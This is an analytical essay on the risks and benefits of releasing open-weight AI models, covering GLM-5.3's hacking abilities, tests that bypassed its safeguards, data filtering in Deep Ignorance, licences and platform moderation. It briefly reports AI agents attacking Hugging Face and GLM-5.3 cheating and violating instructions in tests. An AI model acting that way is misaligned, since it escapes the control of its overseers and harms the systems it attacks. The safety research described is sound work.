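In September, Anthropic published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had restricted to selected defenders five months earlier. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced complete attacks on a component of the Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 56. On a harder internal test of taking over programs, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of 100 tasks and Mythos Preview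 on 6%. With so few successes, either gap could be due to chance.

Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, describes two sessions. In one, GLM-5.3 worked with researchers to find previously unknown flaws in a browser and combine them into an attack that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page. In the other, a smaller version was given public information about two known flaws and built a working attack in eight hours. It needed 20 minutes of a person's attention, and the computing cost $20.40.

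Fasano and colleagues got past the published GLM-5.3 model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, while the same approaches failed against Claude models with safeguards. They concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious hackers can do, but acknowledged that it can also help defenders.

Critics objected that Anthropic sells closed models, is preparing to list its shares, and had released two new models within days of its chief executive's call for a slower pace. They also noted that people have long known users can strip the safeguards from an open model, and that running GLM-5.3 at a useful speed takes an enormous amount of computing power. Most of these objections appear in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*.

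Anthropic's motive deserves less weight here because the company is not the only source. Twelve days earlier, CAISI had published an assessment that also rated GLM-5.3's abilities highly, and Z.ai, which has the opposite commercial interest, had advertised them at launch. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reported that the security company Irregular also saw the model succeed in multistage attacks. Only the claim that Anthropic's own safeguards held still rests mostly on the company's word.

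The critics are right that removing a model's safeguards is not new. The new finding is what GLM-5.3 can do without them, since Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored zero on Anthropic's harder test. Unlike GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 therefore had no open substitute when Z.ai published it.

The objection about computing power applies to a teenager trying to run GLM-5.3 in a bedroom, but much less to an organised criminal group or a government, which can buy or rent the machines. Small gains in access matter most for attackers without such resources, who are also the most likely to choose the cheaper, smaller version.

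These tests are evidence that attackers can do more, but they all took place in isolated environments and don't measure how much more damage criminals have done since August. An attack that works on a browser in a laboratory may fail against an organisation that has installed its updates and watches its network. Investigators also often can't tell which model an attacker used.

### How far open models trail closed ones

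Estimates of how far open-weight models trail in general ability are broadly similar to AISI's estimates for hacking. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average. CAISI found GLM-5.2 comparable to closed models released four to six months earlier, depending on the skill.

| Source | What it compared | Lag |
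|---|---|---|
| Casper and colleagues | General ability, from earlier estimates | 6 to 12 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, on average, as of October 2025 | about 3 months |
| AISI | General ability, from external data | 4 to 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, general ability | about 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | about 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking, open models from early and mid 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
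| AISI | Hacking, open models from 2026 | 4 to 7 months |

The estimates differ partly because they use different tests, and the lag also varies by skill. Kimi K3 rivalled the leading closed models at rebuilding software projects, according to Moonshot, but was far behind them at attacking a browser. An average lag is therefore a poor guide to any particular danger. AISI also warned in July that its figure could not be used to predict whether open models would match the jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview had made in April. GLM-5.3 came close to matching it within about five months.

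Both sides of the argument reasonably cite the short lag between closed and open models. The lag is a good reason to think that one release adds little. If an open model can do only what closed models could already do four months ago, its release introduces no wholly new ability. Some criminals will already have found ways to use the closed versions, and everyone has had a chance to see what such models can do.

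But the lag is also the time defenders have to prepare. Suppose a new closed model can find a certain kind of flaw, and defenders with access to it need six months to repair most of the affected systems. If an open model with the same ability comes out ten months after the closed one, defenders finish four months before anyone can download it, but if it comes out after four months, attackers get it with two months of repairs left. The lag gives a rough idea of how long restricting the closed model helps.

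According to Fasano and colleagues, defenders with access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. They had about five months before GLM-5.3 became available to everyone. Those flaws still have to be fixed on every affected computer, and some organisations take years to install an update.

A short lag between closed and open models also weakens the case for restricting only the closed ones, because a restriction that applies to Anthropic but not to Z.ai mostly determines which company supplies the capability. This may be why people who fear open release and people who resent the closed labs both object to such partial measures.

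### Benefits for defenders and researchers

Hugging Face's investigation of the attack by OpenAI's agents is the best-known case of open models helping a defender. It also illustrates a point Kapoor and colleagues made two years earlier, that a closed service has trouble telling attackers from defenders because both ask it to find flaws in software. Any filter strict enough to stop most attackers will sometimes block a victim who needs help.

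The 10,000 vulnerabilities found with Mythos Preview are evidence against the low-risk judgment, because defenders found them using a closed model. A closed lab can give defenders a head start, whereas publishing the weights gives them to attackers on the same day. But the lab chooses who gets early access, and it is more likely to choose a large software company than a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains a widely used program. Defenders would benefit most if as many of them as possible got early access and the weights were released once the repairs were done, if open models lagged far enough behind closed ones to allow it.

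The evidence that open weights help is stronger for research. AISI is a public body that warns about open weights, yet its Model Transparency team relies on them for some of its safety work. Kapoor and colleagues note that closed labs regularly retire models, after which nobody can repeat an experiment that used them. Some studies also need a model without filters. One group simulated how people behave online, including toxic remarks that most closed models would have suppressed. Other work, such as tracing a bias to its origin, requires the training data as well as the weights.

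Users of open models also save money. AISI compared pairs of models on tasks that both always solved. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Low prices help a scammer as much as a school, but schools, businesses and hobbyists far outnumber scammers, so ordinary users probably get most of the benefit.

### What the evidence does to each claim

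The claim that misuse does little harm is false in general, because open image models have done serious harm and their open weights contributed to it. For biological weapons, the evidence fairly well supports the claim for novices using models up to mid-2025, but is unsettled for later models. For hacking, the claim was reasonable in 2024 but is now an open question. GLM-5.3 probably gives capable criminals something they didn't have before, but nobody has measured the consequences.

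Most of the models that hobbyists publish raise none of these concerns. A compressed copy of a two-year-old language model adds almost nothing to what criminals can already download. Members of r/LocalLLaMA who call such releases harmless are very likely right, but it is a mistake to apply the same judgment to the few releases each year that extend what open models can do.

The evidence supports a modest version of the claim that restrictions would not stop bad actors. Nobody can take back published weights, a rival often releases a similar model within months, and an American law would not bind the Chinese developers Z.ai and Moonshot. A determined and well-funded criminal would probably still get hold of a model.

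The evidence does not support the stronger claim that restrictions achieve nothing. Withholding a model that has no open equivalent delays its misuse, and the months before GLM-5.3 were valuable to defenders. Closed safeguards also stopped Fasano and colleagues' attempts to misuse Claude, though an independent test would be stronger evidence than Anthropic's. Action against models specialised for sexual images, and against the sites that share them, could still reduce harm even though the underlying models will remain available.

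The evidence does not settle whether the benefits of releasing models outweigh the harm overall, largely because there is no common measure for a cheaper translation, a safety experiment and harm to a child. For small and ordinary language models they probably do, since the benefits are real and the added risk is slight. For the most capable models, the answer depends on rare, severe events, and a small error in estimating their probability could reverse it. If a release brought benefits worth $1 billion a year and raised the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster, it would break even at an increase of 0.1 percentage points. No existing study could distinguish an increase of 0.05 points from one of 0.2.

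The evidence that loss of control of AI is a remote risk has weakened, and the question remains open. The marginal-risk studies hardly address it, and Kapoor and colleagues explicitly set it aside. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents made a low estimate of this risk harder to defend. Pogorelec reports that GLM-5.3 also violated instructions in Irregular's tests, so the behaviour is not confined to closed models. Neither result shows that a system could permanently escape human control.

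No measurement can settle whether concentrated control of AI is a greater danger than open release, because that means ranking one future danger above another. The evidence supports part of the worry about concentration. According to *Media Monitor*, the eight most capable models on one widely used ranking in October 2026 were all closed, and closed labs decide what their users may ask. Open weights loosen that control by letting other companies build on a model without paying to train it. Kapoor and colleagues put the computing cost of training Meta's Llama 2 models at about $6 million, which a startup that downloads them avoids. But they doubt that open models will do much to reduce concentration among the companies that make chips and sell computing power. People who fear concentrated control most therefore have reason to look beyond weights, particularly now that the dominant chip company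 has agreed to buy the largest site for sharing them.

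## Open projects that have acted on release risk

Some people who publish open models have also withheld models, filtered training data or restricted how others may use their models. A few of them feared an AI catastrophe years before ChatGPT appeared. Support for openness therefore doesn't show how dangerous someone thinks a particular release would be.

### Connor Leahy's copy of GPT-2

In spring 2019, while OpenAI was still holding back the full GPT-2, Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, trained his own version with the same number of weights. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (Leahy, 2019), he estimated that this took about 200 hours and €600 to €800, plus free computing power from Google. He had already published a smaller model, which he believed was the largest GPT-2 then available to the public. He said he would release the full-size model on July 1 "if, and only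 if, no one shows me a convincing reason not to".

A week later, on June 13, Leahy announced that he would keep his version of GPT-2 private. He had talked for an hour with three people from OpenAI, who treated him respectfully but didn't convince him. Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, did. Leahy still believed most of his arguments for publishing the model, but he now thought the precedent mattered more. He expected someone to eventually build something truly dangerous, and he thought that by then researchers would need to be used to delaying a release when a colleague raised a safety concern.

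Leahy also knew by then that his copy of GPT-2 was poor. In *Addendum* (Leahy, 2019), he reported results that OpenAI had helped him check. On two tests of predicting text, where lower is better, GPT-2 scored 18.67 and 8.63, while his model scored 43.79 and 109.47. He doubted that his model was even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2. He kept it private anyway, because someone might use it as a shortcut to a better model and because publishing it would undermine his message.

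Leahy gave up little by withholding a weak model, and a sceptic could add that he may have enjoyed being taken seriously by OpenAI. But his stated reason would have applied equally to a good copy of GPT-2. Two master's students drew the opposite conclusion from a similar experience and published their model, *OpenGPT-2*. Gokaslan and colleagues argued that such models were the best tool for countering machine-written text. Leahy's restraint may have set an example, but it did not keep a model of this size from the public for long.

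### EleutherAI's reasons for publishing

In July 2020 Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao started EleutherAI as a Discord group for people who wanted to replicate GPT-3 in the open. It published GPT-Neo and GPT-J in 2021, and then GPT-NeoX-20B, which was for a time the largest open-source language model. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told the US Senate in a statement that its founders thought OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-3 had stifled innovation and research on the technology's limitations and biases.

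This looks like a reversal of Leahy's position in 2019, but EleutherAI justified it partly by the danger of AI. *Why Release a Large Language Model* describes safety as one of the most important problems anyone could work on, if not the most important. The group thought the first AI system to transform society might be a scaled-up version of existing language models, and argued that researchers needed access to large models, including the weights, to study how such a system might go wrong. GPT-3 already existed and nothing terrible had happened, so EleutherAI was confident that models of that size were not "world-endingly dangerous". It wanted the research done before more dangerous models arrived.

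EleutherAI also thought secrecy would fail. It estimated that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published the paper, because the paper showed that a fairly simple method worked if someone spent enough on it. Several companies had since built similar models. The group guessed that the most dangerous 1% of actors would cause over 99% of the harm, and it thought trying to keep the technology from them was futile. It compared language models to Photoshop and accused companies that sold access to private models of "security theatre".

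The argument depends on percentages that are guesses. If misuse of a model would cause 1,000 cases of harm, and groups that can train their own would cause 990 of them, withholding the weights could prevent at most 10. If those groups would cause 500, it could prevent up to 500. Sexual images are closer to the second situation, since many people who make them could never have trained an image model. The argument was stronger for GPT-3, which volunteers could hope to match with donated computing, than for the most expensive models of 2026.

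EleutherAI said it would not release a model with, say, a quadrillion weights, because nobody could know what such a system might do. That is more than 5,000 times as many weights as GPT-3 had, and much smaller models can now write working attacks on browsers, so size turned out to be a poor criterion. The underlying rule, to publish only models that resemble ones people already have experience with, is more useful. But under that rule, many small steps could still add up to a dangerous release, because each model would look harmless compared with the one before.

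Leahy told VentureBeat, in *Meet the people trying to replicate and open-source OpenAI's GPT-3*, that cheap models of this kind were part of an inevitable trend that one release would not change. According to the Wikipedia article *Connor Leahy*, he later founded the safety company Conjecture and is now US director of ControlAI, which campaigns to prevent human extinction from superintelligent AI. He may have left EleutherAI for reasons unrelated to release, but his move is an example of selection.

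### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

EleutherAI's later work dealt with how easily users can undo a model's safeguards. Safety training usually hides a model's dangerous knowledge without erasing it, so a little more training brings it back. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), by a team mainly from EleutherAI and AISI, tested whether a model would be harder to misuse if the dangerous material were left out of its training data from the start.

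The team filtered the training data in two stages. A program first set aside any document that contained at least two words from a list of suspicious terms, such as "pathogen". More than 90% of documents passed this stage. The team then used a small language model to choose which of the rest to remove. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The team also tried a stricter filter that skipped the second stage and removed everything the list had caught, about 8% of the documents. They then trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on filtered data and some on all the data.

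The researchers tested the filtered models on harmless questions about biology related to weapons. A model could score 46% on the standard multiple-choice version by always choosing the longest answer, so they discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. On a harder version, in which the models never saw the options side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

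The researchers next tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, in about 10,000 steps. (A step is one adjustment of the weights after the model has processed a small batch of text.) The filtered models still resisted relearning it, lasting more than ten times as long as earlier safeguards, which had typically failed within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly disabled the best rival method but did not restore the knowledge in the filtered models.

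O'Brien and colleagues caution that the filter offers limited protection. Their attack took about 17 hours on two of Nvidia's data-centre chips, and someone able to run it could run a longer one. They expect finding good training text to be the bigger obstacle, because the collection they used, together with its test questions, cost more than $200,000 to produce. The filter also did not stop a model from using a dangerous passage pasted into the prompt. A second safeguard helped with that, but every defence failed when the attackers both retrained the model and supplied the passage.

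The researchers point out that anyone who can find the passage can read it without a model, so the model would add little. This is only partly reassuring, because a novice may need someone to explain the passage. The models were also small and weaker than others of their size. A much larger model might work out some of the missing facts from the general biology it had kept, but nobody had tested this.

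O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as abusive language. Other teams' filtered models were sometimes easier to provoke into it. Hacking may also be harder to filter out, because it relies so much on ordinary programming skill.

EleutherAI, which exists to make AI research open, published the models and the code but withheld its dataset of filtered training material out of caution.

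### Licences that forbid harmful uses

As a legal safeguard, the volunteer project BigScience released the weights of its multilingual model BLOOM under a Responsible AI License (RAIL), which lets people use, change and share a model but forbids certain uses. For BLOOM these include breaking the law, spreading verifiably false information and predicting whether somebody will commit a crime. Anyone who publishes a derivative has to attach the same restrictions, much as the GPL makes developers pass on its terms.

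Such licences spread quickly. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, counted 209 models with a RAIL licence on Hugging Face in September 2022, 4,035 in January 2023 and 41,700 in January 2024. By January 2024 they made up 24% of all models that had a licence, second only to the permissive Apache licence at 38%. Several people who proposed RAIL licences co-wrote the paper, but the counts come from Hugging Face's own data. No later count is available.

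The growth in RAIL licences overstates how many developers worried about misuse. The image model Stable Diffusion came with a RAIL licence, and image generators became the largest group of models to carry one. Many hobbyists were probably just passing on the terms they had received. RAIL licences ranked fourth by downloads. But the four experienced developers whom McDuff and colleagues interviewed had deliberately chosen a RAIL licence. They wanted to share their work but were uneasy about some possible uses, which ordinary open-source licences did not address.

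RAIL licences conflict with Freedom 0 and with the Open Source Initiative's rule against restricting fields of endeavor. Some publishers still want the word "open", so one family of these licences is called OpenRAIL. McDuff and colleagues note that the GPL's terms may prevent a developer whose project includes GPL code from choosing an OpenRAIL licence.

Enforcement is the greater difficulty. A person making illegal images at home has already accepted the risk of prison, so breaching a licence is unlikely to worry them. Licences can restrain a company that operates in public. When Stability AI, the maker of Stable Diffusion, prohibited sexually explicit uses from July 31, 2025, Civitai stopped offering Stability's core models in its online image generator, which it said was necessary to remain compliant (*Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change*, 2025). This fits Ehmke's remark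 that companies and their lawyers care about licences.

Hosts can also enforce a licence on their users' behalf. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* describes how Hugging Face removed a model in 2023 that imitated the singing voice of China's leader, Xi Jinping, on the stated ground that the licence of an underlying tool prohibited religious and political activities. Hugging Face said the request came from the rights holder, but outsiders couldn't establish whether officials had pressed for it. A condition that looks like a safeguard in one place can suppress satire in another. Stallman feared similar results from licences in which each developer sets its own bans.

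### GPT-4chan and Hugging Face's rules

Hugging Face had no content policy for models when it faced its first well-known controversy. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a Swiss researcher with a popular YouTube channel, retrained EleutherAI's GPT-J on more than 130 million posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, notorious for racism. He let the model post on the board more than 30,000 times, called it a prank, and uploaded the model to Hugging Face as GPT-4chan.

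Visitors could try Kilcher's model on Hugging Face. A graduate student prompted it four times with harmless tweets and got a racial slur in the first trial and an antisemitic conspiracy theory in the third. Prominent researchers said the experiment was unethical. Three days after the upload, Clément Delangue wrote that he did not support the experiment, but he offered to leave the model up if Kilcher added warnings and disabled the features that made it easy for non-specialists to use. Hugging Face's staff eventually blocked all access. An anonymous user objected that "a model is a tool", an argument the deepfake developers had also used.

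A content policy followed in August 2022, but at first it had clear guidelines only for comments and discussions. In June 2023 Hugging Face extended its rules to models. That August, its list of restricted content included sexual material made without the consent of the people shown, anything that promotes weapons development, and malware. Staff would also consider where a model came from, how its developers handled it and how people had used it. Terms such as "content that harms others" gave them wide discretion.

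As an alternative to removal, Hugging Face also lets publishers gate a model, requiring people to accept the licence and share contact details before they download it. This gives the publisher a record of who downloaded the model and makes the licence easier to enforce in court. Gating can't stop people from passing the file on, so it is most useful for discouraging casual misuse.

### Civitai and the payment firms

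The harm on Civitai was visible long before the site banned it. 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* described a feature that let users offer a reward for a model of a chosen person. Many requests were for celebrities and influencers, almost all of them women, and at least one was for a private individual. The rewards were in a virtual currency that people could buy with real money.

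Civitai changed its rules in 2025, when its ability to take payments was at risk. It banned several kinds of content, including depictions of incest and self-harm, and made models of real people harder to find and to earn money from. 404 Media's *Civitai Is Banning AI-Generated Incest and Diapers* attributes these changes to payment processors, and also quotes Civitai on growing scrutiny from regulators and the public. The site still had to stop taking credit cards from May 23, as 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported.

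Civitai announced in its *Policy Update* (2025) that it would remove every model and image of a real person, including innocuous ones. It described the change as "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners". According to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, the company also cited new laws in the United States and Europe.

Some members organised on Discord to save the banned models, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* traced thousands of them to new copies on Hugging Face. Tensor.Art, a similar image site, soon announced its own restrictions, also under pressure from payment firms, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. Most of the hobbyists Kang and colleagues interviewed wanted platforms to ban seriously harmful models, but a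 few determined people are enough to keep a file in circulation. The ban probably still made the models harder to find, especially for people who had relied on Civitai's search page and image generator.

### Where the pressure came from

| Action | Who pressed for it | Was the harm visible? | What stayed open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leahy withholds his GPT-2 copy, 2019 | A safety researcher, after Leahy had asked for objections | No | His code and smaller models |
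| BigScience restricts uses of BLOOM, 2022 | The developers | Mostly not | The weights, with conditions |
| Hugging Face blocks GPT-4chan, 2022 | Other AI researchers and users | Yes, in the public demo | The site and GPT-J |
| Deep Ignorance, 2025 | Researchers at EleutherAI and AISI | No | Weights and code, but not the filtered material |
| Civitai bans models of real people, 2025 | Payment firms, with new laws and press reports | Yes, for years | The site and its other models |

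People inside open projects acted on harm before anyone could see it, but they already thought a great deal about safety. The deepfake project banned sexual content after the abuse had become notorious. Visible harm wasn't always enough to prompt action. Civitai's users could see whom the bounties targeted, but the site kept the bounties until it was about to lose its income.

Leahy was the only one who withheld a whole model. The others restricted something narrower, and all of the projects carried on, which is some evidence against the fear that a concession on safety would end a project. For Civitai, refusing to act looked like the bigger threat. However, these cases include only projects that acted, so they can't show how often open projects face a similar concern and do nothing. A project that collapsed after adopting strict rules would also be easy to overlook.

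### Whether insiders' warnings carry more weight

Members of open communities will probably listen to one another more than to a closed lab. A developer who publishes weights and still warns about a model has no rival product to protect, and so seems less likely to raise a false alarm. A fellow member also knows the software and is harder to dismiss as someone who wants to ban it.

GPT-4chan fits this expectation best, since researchers who used Hugging Face complained and the company acted within days. But the complaint was specific and easy to check, because anyone could open the demo and read the slurs. A closed lab might have acted the same way on the same evidence. Company staff responding to users are also a different audience from hobbyists on a forum.

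Leahy's case is more ambiguous. OpenAI's staff failed to persuade him, while Shlegeris, an outsider with no commercial stake, succeeded, as source discounting would predict. But Shlegeris belonged to a safety institute, not to the open-source community, and the norm Leahy accepted was the one OpenAI had been asking for. Leahy also credited OpenAI's staff with explaining considerations he had missed. The order of the conversations may have mattered as much as who was speaking.

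EleutherAI's work with AISI shows that some open developers will collaborate with a public body that warns about open weights. But they are professional researchers, so their willingness is weak evidence of how a hobbyist who wants a model without refusals would act. The Civitai members who saved the banned models ignored the site itself, which was about as close to their community as an institution can be.

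None of these cases lets us compare reactions to the same warning from two sources, and the most detailed one relies on one student's account of changing his mind. The forum posts that Lee and colleagues collected end months before *Deep Ignorance* came out, so they can't show whether members of r/LocalLLaMA took the danger more seriously when EleutherAI described it.
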